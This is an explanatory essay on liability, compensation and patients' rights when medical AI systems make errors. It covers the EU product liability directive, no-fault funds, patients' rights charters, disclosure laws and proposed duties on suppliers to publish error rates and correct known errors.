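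The new directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or the vendor's servers. This settles a question still in dispute in 2021, when Holm, Stanton and Bartlett noted in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that some jurisdictions might not count pure software as goods. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard allows some errors, so missing one fracture would not normally make a fracture-detection program defective if it performed as well as its published figures.

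The directive also narrows two of the manufacturer's defences. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. Now it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The second defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The manufacturer must now show that this was true for the whole period in which it controlled the product.

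Suppose the hip fracture case happens in Germany in 2027. The vendor sells the program in January, and it works well. In February the scanner's manufacturer changes how the scanner processes images, and the program starts to fail. The vendor discovers the defect in March but has not supplied the necessary update by June. Under the old rules, it could have argued that its product was sound when sold. Under the new ones, it is potentially liable for failing to supply the update, and it could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the defect.

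Courts will also be able to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the vendor refused to hand over its test results from March, the court would presume that the program was defective. The September correction would not by itself prove a defect, since under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. If the correction introduced a new error that harmed another patient, the vendor could be liable for that too. Companies therefore have reason to update quickly and to test each update for new errors.

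The directive covers manufacturers and some others in the supply chain, so claims against the hospital or radiologist would normally still fall under national negligence law. A hospital that substantially modified the program, perhaps by retraining it on its own patients' data, could take on a manufacturer's liability. For some years, two hospitals with the same program may face different rules if one bought it before the deadline. A substantial modification, including one made through an update, can bring an older program under the new rules.

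Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. The German cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, which still had to pass parliament. The deadline matters because a patient generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A patient there could have a weaker claim than a patient with the same injury in a country that met the deadline.

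### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues argue that lawsuits are a poor way to deal with AI errors, and that patients should receive compensation without having to prove fault. They consider only systems that advise clinicians. In their example, a junior doctor in a busy emergency department asks an AI system about a patient with chest pain. It gives a 76% probability of one condition, 13% of another and 11% of several others combined. She treats the most likely condition, which fits the symptoms, but the patient has one of the rare ones and the treatment harms him. She has been told that the system is more accurate than the average specialist, so it seems harsh to call her negligent. As AI improves, patients may suffer fewer errors but find it harder to win compensation for those that remain.

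One proposed solution is to treat the AI system as a legal person that can be negligent, with insurance to pay for its mistakes. A court would then have to compare the system with something, and Holm and colleagues think a doctor is the wrong comparator. Hospitals introduce AI knowing that it reaches its answers differently from people, so an error that is obvious to a doctor need not be obvious by the system's own logic. Phrases such as "should have known" also make no sense for a program without a mind.

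Comparing the AI with another AI system does not work as a test of negligence either. Two systems can each identify 97% of patients with a certain cancer but miss different people. If their errors were independent, each system would catch 97% of the patients the other missed. A rule that an AI is negligent whenever a comparable AI would have been right would therefore make almost every error by either system negligent, even though the two are equally good.

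This argument is a convincing reason not to put the program itself on trial, but a weaker objection to ordinary claims against companies. In the hip fracture case, the court has to decide whether a reasonable company would have warned its customers in March, not how a reasonable program would have read the X-ray, and it can compare the company with others. A hospital choosing between AI and doctors can also still compare their error rates.

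Under a no-fault system, a patient would only have to show that the outcome was unexpected and harmful. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. It pays for injuries that were not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of treatment, and in return injured people cannot sue for damages. Holm and colleagues suggest that governments, AI developers and others could pay into a fund that patients could claim from without working out whether the doctor, the data or the model had failed.

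They acknowledge several objections. Cost most often stops these schemes, because more patients qualify for payment, even if legal costs fall. Somebody must also decide how serious an injury has to be and which outcomes count as unexpected. Known errors complicate the second decision. If a vendor has published a 6% miss rate, an insurer could argue that missed fractures are an expected result of using the program. The scheme would need a rule that an error can count as unexpected for the patient it harms, even if its rate across thousands of patients is predictable.

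Critics also say that no-fault systems weaken deterrence. This objection is strongest for known errors, because a vendor that kept quiet from March to June would pay no more than one that had warned everybody on the first day. Holm and colleagues propose that the fund could take over patients' legal rights and recover its money from manufacturers whose design or production failures caused the harm. The woman with the broken hip would then get compensation promptly, and the fund, which has more money and expertise than she does, would argue with the vendor about what the vendor knew.

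Under common enterprise liability, which David Vladeck proposed and Sullivan and Schweikart describe, patients would also not have to identify who caused an injury. Everyone involved in making and using the system would share the cost, without any finding of fault. But if the shares were fixed, the hospital and radiologist would pay for a fault that only the vendor knew about. No-fault payment is easiest to justify for errors that nobody could have anticipated. When a company has a dated record of the error and sent no warning, fault is much easier to prove, and there is good reason for the law to make that company bear the cost.

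## What a patients' bill of rights for AI might contain

A patients' bill of rights lists what patients may demand from those who treat them, ideally before anything goes wrong, whereas a claim for compensation begins after the harm. Deng wants to add two demands about AI to such a list. Most of these lists have no legal force of their own, and the ones proposed for AI deal mainly with notice, consent and human involvement. None of the proposals compared below would clearly entitle a patient to know how often a program is wrong. A patient who knows only that a hospital used AI can't judge how far to trust the result.

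### Charters and their legal force

The best-known European list is Active Citizenship Network's *European Charter of Patients' Rights* (2002), which has fourteen rights. Its right to safety includes freedom from "harm caused by the poor functioning of health services, medical malpractice and errors". Taken literally, this forbids every medical error, and no health service could comply. The charter attaches more modest duties to this right, requiring hospitals to monitor risks continuously, maintain electronic devices properly and train the people who operate them.

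The charter's separate right to quality entitles patients to care that meets "precise standards". Authorities set these standards after public consultation and periodically review them. Although the charter's drafters were not thinking of AI, the standards could include limits on error rates, such as a maximum miss rate for an X-ray program.

No parliament adopted the charter, which the network offered "for consideration" by governments, EU institutions and civil society. Active Citizenship Network's *What is a Charter of Rights* describes such a text as a product of citizens' complaints, "not legal or technical". Campaigners can quote the charter and legislators can copy it, but a patient cannot win a case by citing it alone.

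WHO's *Patient safety rights charter* is a more official precedent with much the same limitation. It starts from estimates that health care harms about one patient in ten and that more than half of this harm is preventable. It affirms safety as a core right of patients and is meant to help governments write policies and laws. The word "preventable" is important for AI because it excludes errors that nobody could have avoided.

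Some statements of patients' rights are legally binding. HHR Guide's *What are the current practices in the area of patient care* covers both the 2002 charter and the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, a 1997 treaty that binds the countries that have ratified it. The treaty requires medical treatment to follow professional obligations and standards, which is much weaker than a right to freedom from errors. American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must respect a federal list of patients' rights, including care in a safe setting and a grievance procedure. A hospital that ignores the list can lose its Medicare funding. A bill of rights for AI could be enforced in the same way, as a condition of payment.

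Lawyers have also tended to treat safety and patients' rights as separate matters. *Patients' rights from recognition to implementation* explains that patients' rights traditionally protect a person's private sphere, while safe, high-quality treatment falls under consumer protection. This may be why people who draft patients' rights for medical AI write so much about consent and privacy and leave accuracy to device regulators.

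### What the AI proposals would give patients

Deng proposes two clauses, no training errors and the capacity for retraining when new errors appear. Both are unusual in dealing directly with mistakes. But Deng doesn't set a deadline, propose a penalty or say who would owe these duties, and neither clause includes an error rate.

The Light Collective, an American patient advocacy group, published seven patients' rights for AI in June 2024. Twelve patient advocates wrote them after meetings that began in December 2023, according to *Patient Participation in AI for Health Curriculum* (Ostherr, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In the draft, as summarised in *Patient advocates explore a patient bill of rights for AI* (Heath), patients would help to govern AI, and AI would have an independent duty to them, comparable to a doctor's oath. Patients would see the evidence that AI works in their care, and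 could opt out of its decisions or appeal against them. The remaining rights cover security, legal action after harm and a share of the benefits.

National Nurses United, a nurses' union, issued its own bill of rights for nurses and patients in April 2024. It would require testing before sale and monitoring by a regulator afterwards, and developers and hospitals would have to show that a system is safe. Patients would have to opt in before anyone used AI to diagnose or treat them, and they could get a second opinion. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as one of the most forceful opponents of AI at work in the labour movement. The union's interest in protecting jobs is a reason to read its claims about human care critically, but its demand for testing is reasonable regardless of that interest.

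The most detailed legal proposal comes from van Kolfschooten (2024), in *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights*. It collects 14 rights that EU countries already recognise in some form and adds five:

- not to be subject to automated medical decision-making
- meaningful human contact
- mental privacy, meaning control over data about one's own brain
- digital health literacy
- access to new healthcare technologies.

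Van Kolfschooten would like these to become a binding EU regulation eventually, but suggests starting with a non-binding recommendation because of the political climate.

Thomas Ploug and co-authors published a commentary in 2025 on the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk and places most of its duties on developers. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, they argue that this approach does too little about inaccuracy, opacity and bias, and could lead to overtreatment, undertreatment and discrimination. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* similarly criticises the Act for leaving patients out until after a system has harmed them. *From Bench to Bedside* cites the legal scholar Ebers, who points out that EU device law covers the manufacturer but not the health professionals who use the device.

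The criticism is fair about enforcement, since a patient can do little with a duty owed only to a regulator. But rights don't necessarily protect patients better than risk rules do, because a regulator who keeps an inaccurate program off the market protects even people who are unconscious or have never heard of AI.

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) proposes rights to know about AI, to choose and contest its role, and to have meaningful human involvement. The table shows how close five of the proposals come to giving patients a right to know an error rate.

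| Proposal | Closest provision |
|---|---|
| Deng | No training errors, and retraining when new errors appear |
| Light Collective | Access to evidence of how well AI works |
| National Nurses United | Testing before sale, and access to the research behind a recommendation |
| van Kolfschooten | A general right to healthcare of good quality |
| Yu | Stronger protection where AI could do more harm |

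A supplier could satisfy the Light Collective's wording with a favourable study from one hospital, and the nurses' wording with many papers that few patients could interpret. Regulators have not settled the matter either. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a program that detects sepsis, and said, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

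### What patients want and know

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report that 72% think it is extremely or very important that healthcare providers tell them when using AI in their care. The share who want to be told varies by task.

| Task | Want to be told |
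|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% |

Of those surveyed, 63% would like more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21% are comfortable with the say they have.

Most know little about whether or how AI is already used in their care. Asked if a provider had used it, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were unsure. Some who said no are probably mistaken, because patients have no obvious way to notice software that reads a scan. Fewer than a quarter of those who said yes, or about 3.5% of all adults, understood very well how the provider had used AI. People with postgraduate degrees were more than twice as likely to say yes as those with a high school education or less. A right that works only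 for patients who know to ask would therefore help the best-informed patients most.

The published results contain nothing on error rates. They are good evidence that people want to be notified, but they don't show whether people would also want a miss rate or how they would use one.

### Telling patients that AI was used

Six rights recur in these proposals or follow from the argument about known errors. For each, someone must be obliged to uphold it, and an inspector must be able to check whether they have.

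| Right | Who would owe it | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| To know that AI was used | Hospital or clinic | Compare the program's logs with the notices sent to patients |
| To know its error rate for similar people | Supplier, with the hospital passing it on | Recalculate the rate from the test results |
| To an explanation | Treating clinician, with information from the supplier | Ask a sample of patients what they understood |
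| To refuse AI or get a human review | Hospital or clinic | Count requests, waiting times and changed results |
| To have an error corrected and hear about it | Supplier for the correction, hospital for the news | Trace a sample of confirmed errors from the first report to the letter |
| To compensation | Supplier, hospital or a common fund | Compare claims with payments and delays |

Legislators have gone furthest in granting the right to know that AI was used. Tanner reports that American state legislatures considered more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July. Censinet's *The Informed Consent Frontier* names disclosure laws in California and Texas as examples of an inconsistent patchwork. Since January 2025, California has required a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical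 information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* reports that California added three more laws affecting health care in autumn 2026.

In the EU, the AI Act as adopted requires those who use certain high-risk systems to inform the people affected. The duty covers emergency triage software but not most diagnostic software, which is classed as high-risk under a different provision. The Act could therefore entitle patients to know that software was used to rank them in the emergency queue, but not that it was used to read their X-ray.

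Hatherley opposes a general duty on clinicians to disclose their use of AI, and finds none of four possible grounds for it convincing: the risk to patients, their rights, the relevance of the information to their decisions, and their autonomy. Hatherley also worries, as described earlier, that disclosure can shift responsibility onto patients.

A notice that says only "we used AI" gives a patient very little information, because it could refer to software that sharpens an image or to software that decides whether a woman with a painful hip goes home. But Hatherley's argument is weaker against notice than against treating notice as consent. The woman with the missed hip fracture could not ask for a second reading, or later sue the vendor, if she never learned that the program existed. A hospital can tell her without asking her to sign anything away. Yu suggests that the notice should describe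 what the AI does in the patient's care and which decisions remain with people, which would also solve much of the problem of empty notices.

Clinicians have a more practical worry about time. If a hospital performs 200,000 scans a year and staff spend one minute explaining AI before each, the explanations would take about 3,300 hours, roughly the working time of two full-time employees. A line in the result letter would take almost no staff time. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2025) favours tiered disclosure, so that practitioners tell patients about higher-risk systems and don't waste time on trivial ones. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports a right to know about generative AI now but says notice may become less necessary as such tools become routine. This is plausible for note-taking but less so for diagnosis,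 where patients can use the information however common the software is.

Detailed notices can also change whether patients consent. According to Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, consent at NYU Langone Health fell from 81.6% to 55.3% when patients received details about data storage. The drop suggests that the shorter notice left out something patients cared about, though a hospital could also see it as a reason to keep notices short.

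### An error rate for people like oneself

Hospitals can already find some of this information in the labelling the FDA requires for eye tests like IDx-DR and in the instructions EU device law requires, but neither rule requires doctors to tell patients the figures. Patients' general right to be told about a procedure's risks may sometimes cover a test's miss rate, depending on the country and how important the risk is.

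A useful notice would give the error rate for the result the patient received. In the specialist clinic described earlier, 2.7% of people with a normal result from the imaginary device had the disease. The result letter could read: "Of every 1,000 people at this clinic with a normal result, about 27 have the disease. Come back if your symptoms continue." The hospital needs local figures to write this, because the same device's normal results were wrong far less often in a screening programme.

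The main objection is that there is no natural limit to how narrowly "people like oneself" can be defined. Suppose a supplier has tested its program on 1,000 people with a disease, and divides them by sex, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three types of scanner. This makes 120 groups averaging about eight people each. Even if the program catches the disease in all eight members of a group, it could still miss 31% of such patients. A patient told "no misses in your group" would therefore know less than one told the overall rate.

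A rule could avoid this by listing a few groupings in advance, such as sex, broad age group and type of scanner, and requiring tests to include enough people with the disease in each group. If a group had too few, the supplier would have to state that the rate for that group is unknown. This is worth telling patients, because a 25-year-old whose scan was analyzed by a program tested almost entirely on people over 60 has good reason to want a radiologist to look at it.

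Error rates might also frighten people away from good tests. A 13% miss rate sounds alarming to someone who doesn't know that the alternative might miss more. The notice should therefore include the usual alternative's error rate if someone has measured it on comparable patients.

### An explanation

Patients who ask for an explanation may want to know why the program gave this result for this scan. Or they may want to know what the program is for, what information it used and how the doctor used its answer. National Nurses United wants the first kind of explanation, at least for language models. It thinks patients and clinicians should be able to interpret these models' reasoning.

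European law gives parts of both. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. The EU's highest court held in 2025 that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. The AI Act as adopted adds a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, but again leaves out most diagnostic devices. The United States has no general equivalent for medical AI, although ordinary rules on informed consent may require a doctor to explain a diagnosis.

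An explanation of a single result can be plausible but wrong. A program may highlight a patch of lung on an X-ray even though a marker in the corner influenced its answer more. In the experiment with the language model CORA, physicians who thought a source supported its wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct one. A duty to explain results could therefore make some errors more persuasive.

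The second kind of explanation is easier to provide and to check. A doctor can tell a patient that the program checks only for fractures, that it used the X-ray but not the medical history, and that it does badly on images from one type of scanner. An inspector can compare these statements with the supplier's documentation. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether an account of a neural network's reasoning is true.

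### Refusing AI, or asking for a person

The strongest existing right comes from the GDPR, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The right has exceptions, and it normally would not apply when a doctor makes the final decision. In 2023, however, the EU's highest court held in a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* applies this ruling to medicine. If a clinic almost always follows its program, a patient could argue that the program has in effect made the decision. The argument is promising, but courts would have to extend reasoning about credit to medical care.

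American states have chosen more specific rules. California requires a licensed clinician, not AI alone, to make any health insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. A ban protects people who would not think to refuse a chatbot, but it also takes the choice away from people who would prefer one to a long wait for a therapist.

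Utah has taken the opposite approach with a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic helps renew existing prescriptions. Tanner reports that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request in the first phase. The state's medical licensing board nevertheless recommended in April 2026 that Utah suspend the programme pending discussion, because it believes that a renewal requires a clinical reassessment. The dispute shows that the content of human review matters, since a practitioner who only approves a request on a screen provides less protection than one who checks recent blood tests first.

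Yu describes cases where a right to refuse would fail. In an emergency there may be no time to offer a choice, and unconscious patients, young children and people with delirium cannot make one. Refusal is also meaningless if the clinic has no reasonable alternative. For example, if nobody at a clinic can read X-rays until Monday, a patient who declines the program gets no reading over the weekend.

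Care without AI can also be worse. Judging by the Swedish breast screening trial, if a woman insisted on two radiologists without AI, screening would be less likely to find an existing cancer and would take more of the radiologists' time. She may have reasons to insist, and in most countries she could decline screening altogether. But the hospital should tell her about the difference, and other patients probably should not always have to wait longer because of her choice.

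A right to a second opinion avoids some of these difficulties. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that the opinion could come from another, independent AI system instead of a physician. This makes sense if the second system makes different mistakes. Two products trained on the same archive, including its wrong labels, might make many of the same mistakes, so the hospital would need to know how often both are wrong about the same patients. A human reviewer should record an opinion before seeing the program's answer, because otherwise the reviewer may largely repeat it.

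### Correction, notification and compensation

Patients already have rights to correct their records. The 2002 charter includes one, as does the GDPR in Europe, and US privacy rules let patients request an amendment, to which the provider must normally respond within 60 days. These rights apply to one person's record. If a program misses a pneumonia and the file records healthy lungs, the patient can have the entry changed, but that correction doesn't legally require anyone to change the program.

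Device law covers part of that gap. In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must normally report the correction to the FDA within ten working days. This duty begins only when the company makes a correction, so it does little about errors that a company leaves in place. Some places also require hospitals to tell patients about serious harm. Pennsylvania hospitals must do so in writing within seven days of discovering a serious event. But a missed diagnosis may not count as a serious event until it has harmed the patient, when a warning is less useful.

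The objection to a broader duty is that it could cause a lot of work and worry. In the earlier example of an update, running the new version on 10,000 old images changed 500 results, of which only 300 were corrections. If the hospital immediately wrote to all 500 people, it would falsely tell 200 of them that their original result had been wrong. Doctors should review the files first. The hospital should then write to people whose treatment could still change and to people the error has harmed, who may want compensation even when treatment can no longer help.

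The 2002 charter would have health services pay compensation "even when the ultimate responsibility cannot be absolutely determined". A no-fault fund would fit this wording, while the Light Collective's right of action implies lawsuits. The main obstacle to a fund is cost, whereas patients who sue would mainly struggle to prove their case. A bill of rights could make proof easier by guaranteeing patients access to records showing which version of a program was used on them, what result it gave and what the supplier knew about its faults at the time.

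### Deng's clauses rewritten as duties

All six rights depend on somebody measuring errors and keeping records, and patients are badly placed to make that happen. According to Bar-Ilan University, *The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming article co-written by Tamar Tavory, argues that AI regulation treats patients too much as independent holders of rights. Patients are often anxious, confused or reliant on a professional's judgement, so giving them notice and involving a human are necessary but not enough. This is a good reason to write the central clauses as duties that apply whether or not a patient invokes them.

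Deng's demands could become five such duties. The time limits are illustrative.

1. The supplier publishes how often each version of its program misses the disease and how often it raises a false alarm, with the range of uncertainty, the date, the place and the patient groups. It measures both rates on patients whose data it did not use to build that version.
2. The hospital compares the program's results with later diagnoses, re-examines a random sample of the patients it has cleared, and reports errors to the supplier.
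3. The supplier keeps a public register of known kinds of error. It adds each new kind, and warns every customer, within seven days of confirming it.
4. Within 90 days of that entry, the supplier corrects the error, stops the program's use on the affected patients, or publishes a reason for leaving the error in place. The regulator can reject the reason.
5. The hospital tells patients about a confirmed error if it has harmed them or if their treatment could still change.

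The first and fourth are the closest replacements for Deng's two clauses. The table compares Deng's wording with the main alternatives, including a published error rate combined with a required minimum.

| Clause | Would permit | Would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| No training errors | A program that matches every label in its archive but that nobody has tried on a new patient | A well-tested program that disagrees with one training label, even a wrong one |
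| Ability to retrain | Almost any neural network, even if its supplier never retrains it | A program that nobody can change any more |
| Published error rate | The eye test IDx-DR, but also a poor program with an honest label | A program with results only from its training data |
| Published error rate and a required minimum | IDx-DR, if the minimum is 85% sensitivity and the measured figure counts | A sepsis warning that misses two-thirds of cases |
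| Register of known errors | Continued sale of a program that fails on one scanner, once customers have a warning | Selling it while keeping the fault secret |
| Deadline to correct or justify | An error that nobody can remove without doing greater harm | A removable error that the supplier ignores |

Requiring suppliers to publish a range of uncertainty would allow programs for rare diseases while showing how uncertain their accuracy is. A supplier that had found only 40 people with a disease, and whose program missed none of them, could sell it under the third clause in the table, but would have to state that the program might still miss about 7% of cases. Under the fourth clause, a regulator would have to decide whether the minimum applies to the measured rate or to the bottom of the range. IDx-DR would meet an 85% minimum if it applied to the measured rate, but not if it applied to the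 bottom of the range, which was 81.8%.

The register should list kinds of error rather than individual cases, partly for privacy and partly because even the best possible program might make some of the same misses. An entry such as "Misses pneumonia behind the heart" would give the number of confirmed cases, the estimated miss rate and advice to doctors. The record of a single missed pneumonia on 3 March would stay in the supplier's confidential file until it formed part of a pattern. An inspector could check that file for patterns the supplier had overlooked.

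Suppliers might still avoid confirming errors, because confirmation starts the seven-day deadline. The second duty makes this harder by giving hospitals their own evidence, and a rule could also start the deadline once a supplier has received a set number of similar reports. To give suppliers a legal reason to publish early, legislators could provide that a prompt entry in the register is not by itself proof of a defect in court, but that a late one can count against the supplier.

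The option to justify an error is the easiest to abuse, because a supplier could write "benefit outweighs risk" beside every entry. The regulator should require evidence of how many patients the error affects, how the supplier has tried to correct it, and what would happen to those patients without the program. Each justification should also expire, perhaps after a year, because an error that is impossible to correct now may be easy to correct once the supplier has more data. The supplier would need to test any corrected version before it replaced the old one, since retraining can introduce new errors.

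Device regulators are the obvious bodies to enforce the supplier's duties, and whoever pays hospitals could enforce the hospital's duties. An American state could probably impose duties on hospitals more easily than on suppliers, because federal law blocks states from adding some requirements for devices. Patients would have the right to read the register, to complain if an entry was missing and to receive a written answer within a fixed time, as the 2002 charter already proposes for complaints in general.

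Under these duties, the vendor that learned in March that its program missed hip fractures on one type of scanner could have kept selling it for other scanners, but would have had to warn hospitals within a week. By June it would have had to correct the fault, stop the program's use on that scanner or publicly defend its delay. When the woman came in that month, the radiologist might still have overlooked her fracture, but would have known not to rely on the program.
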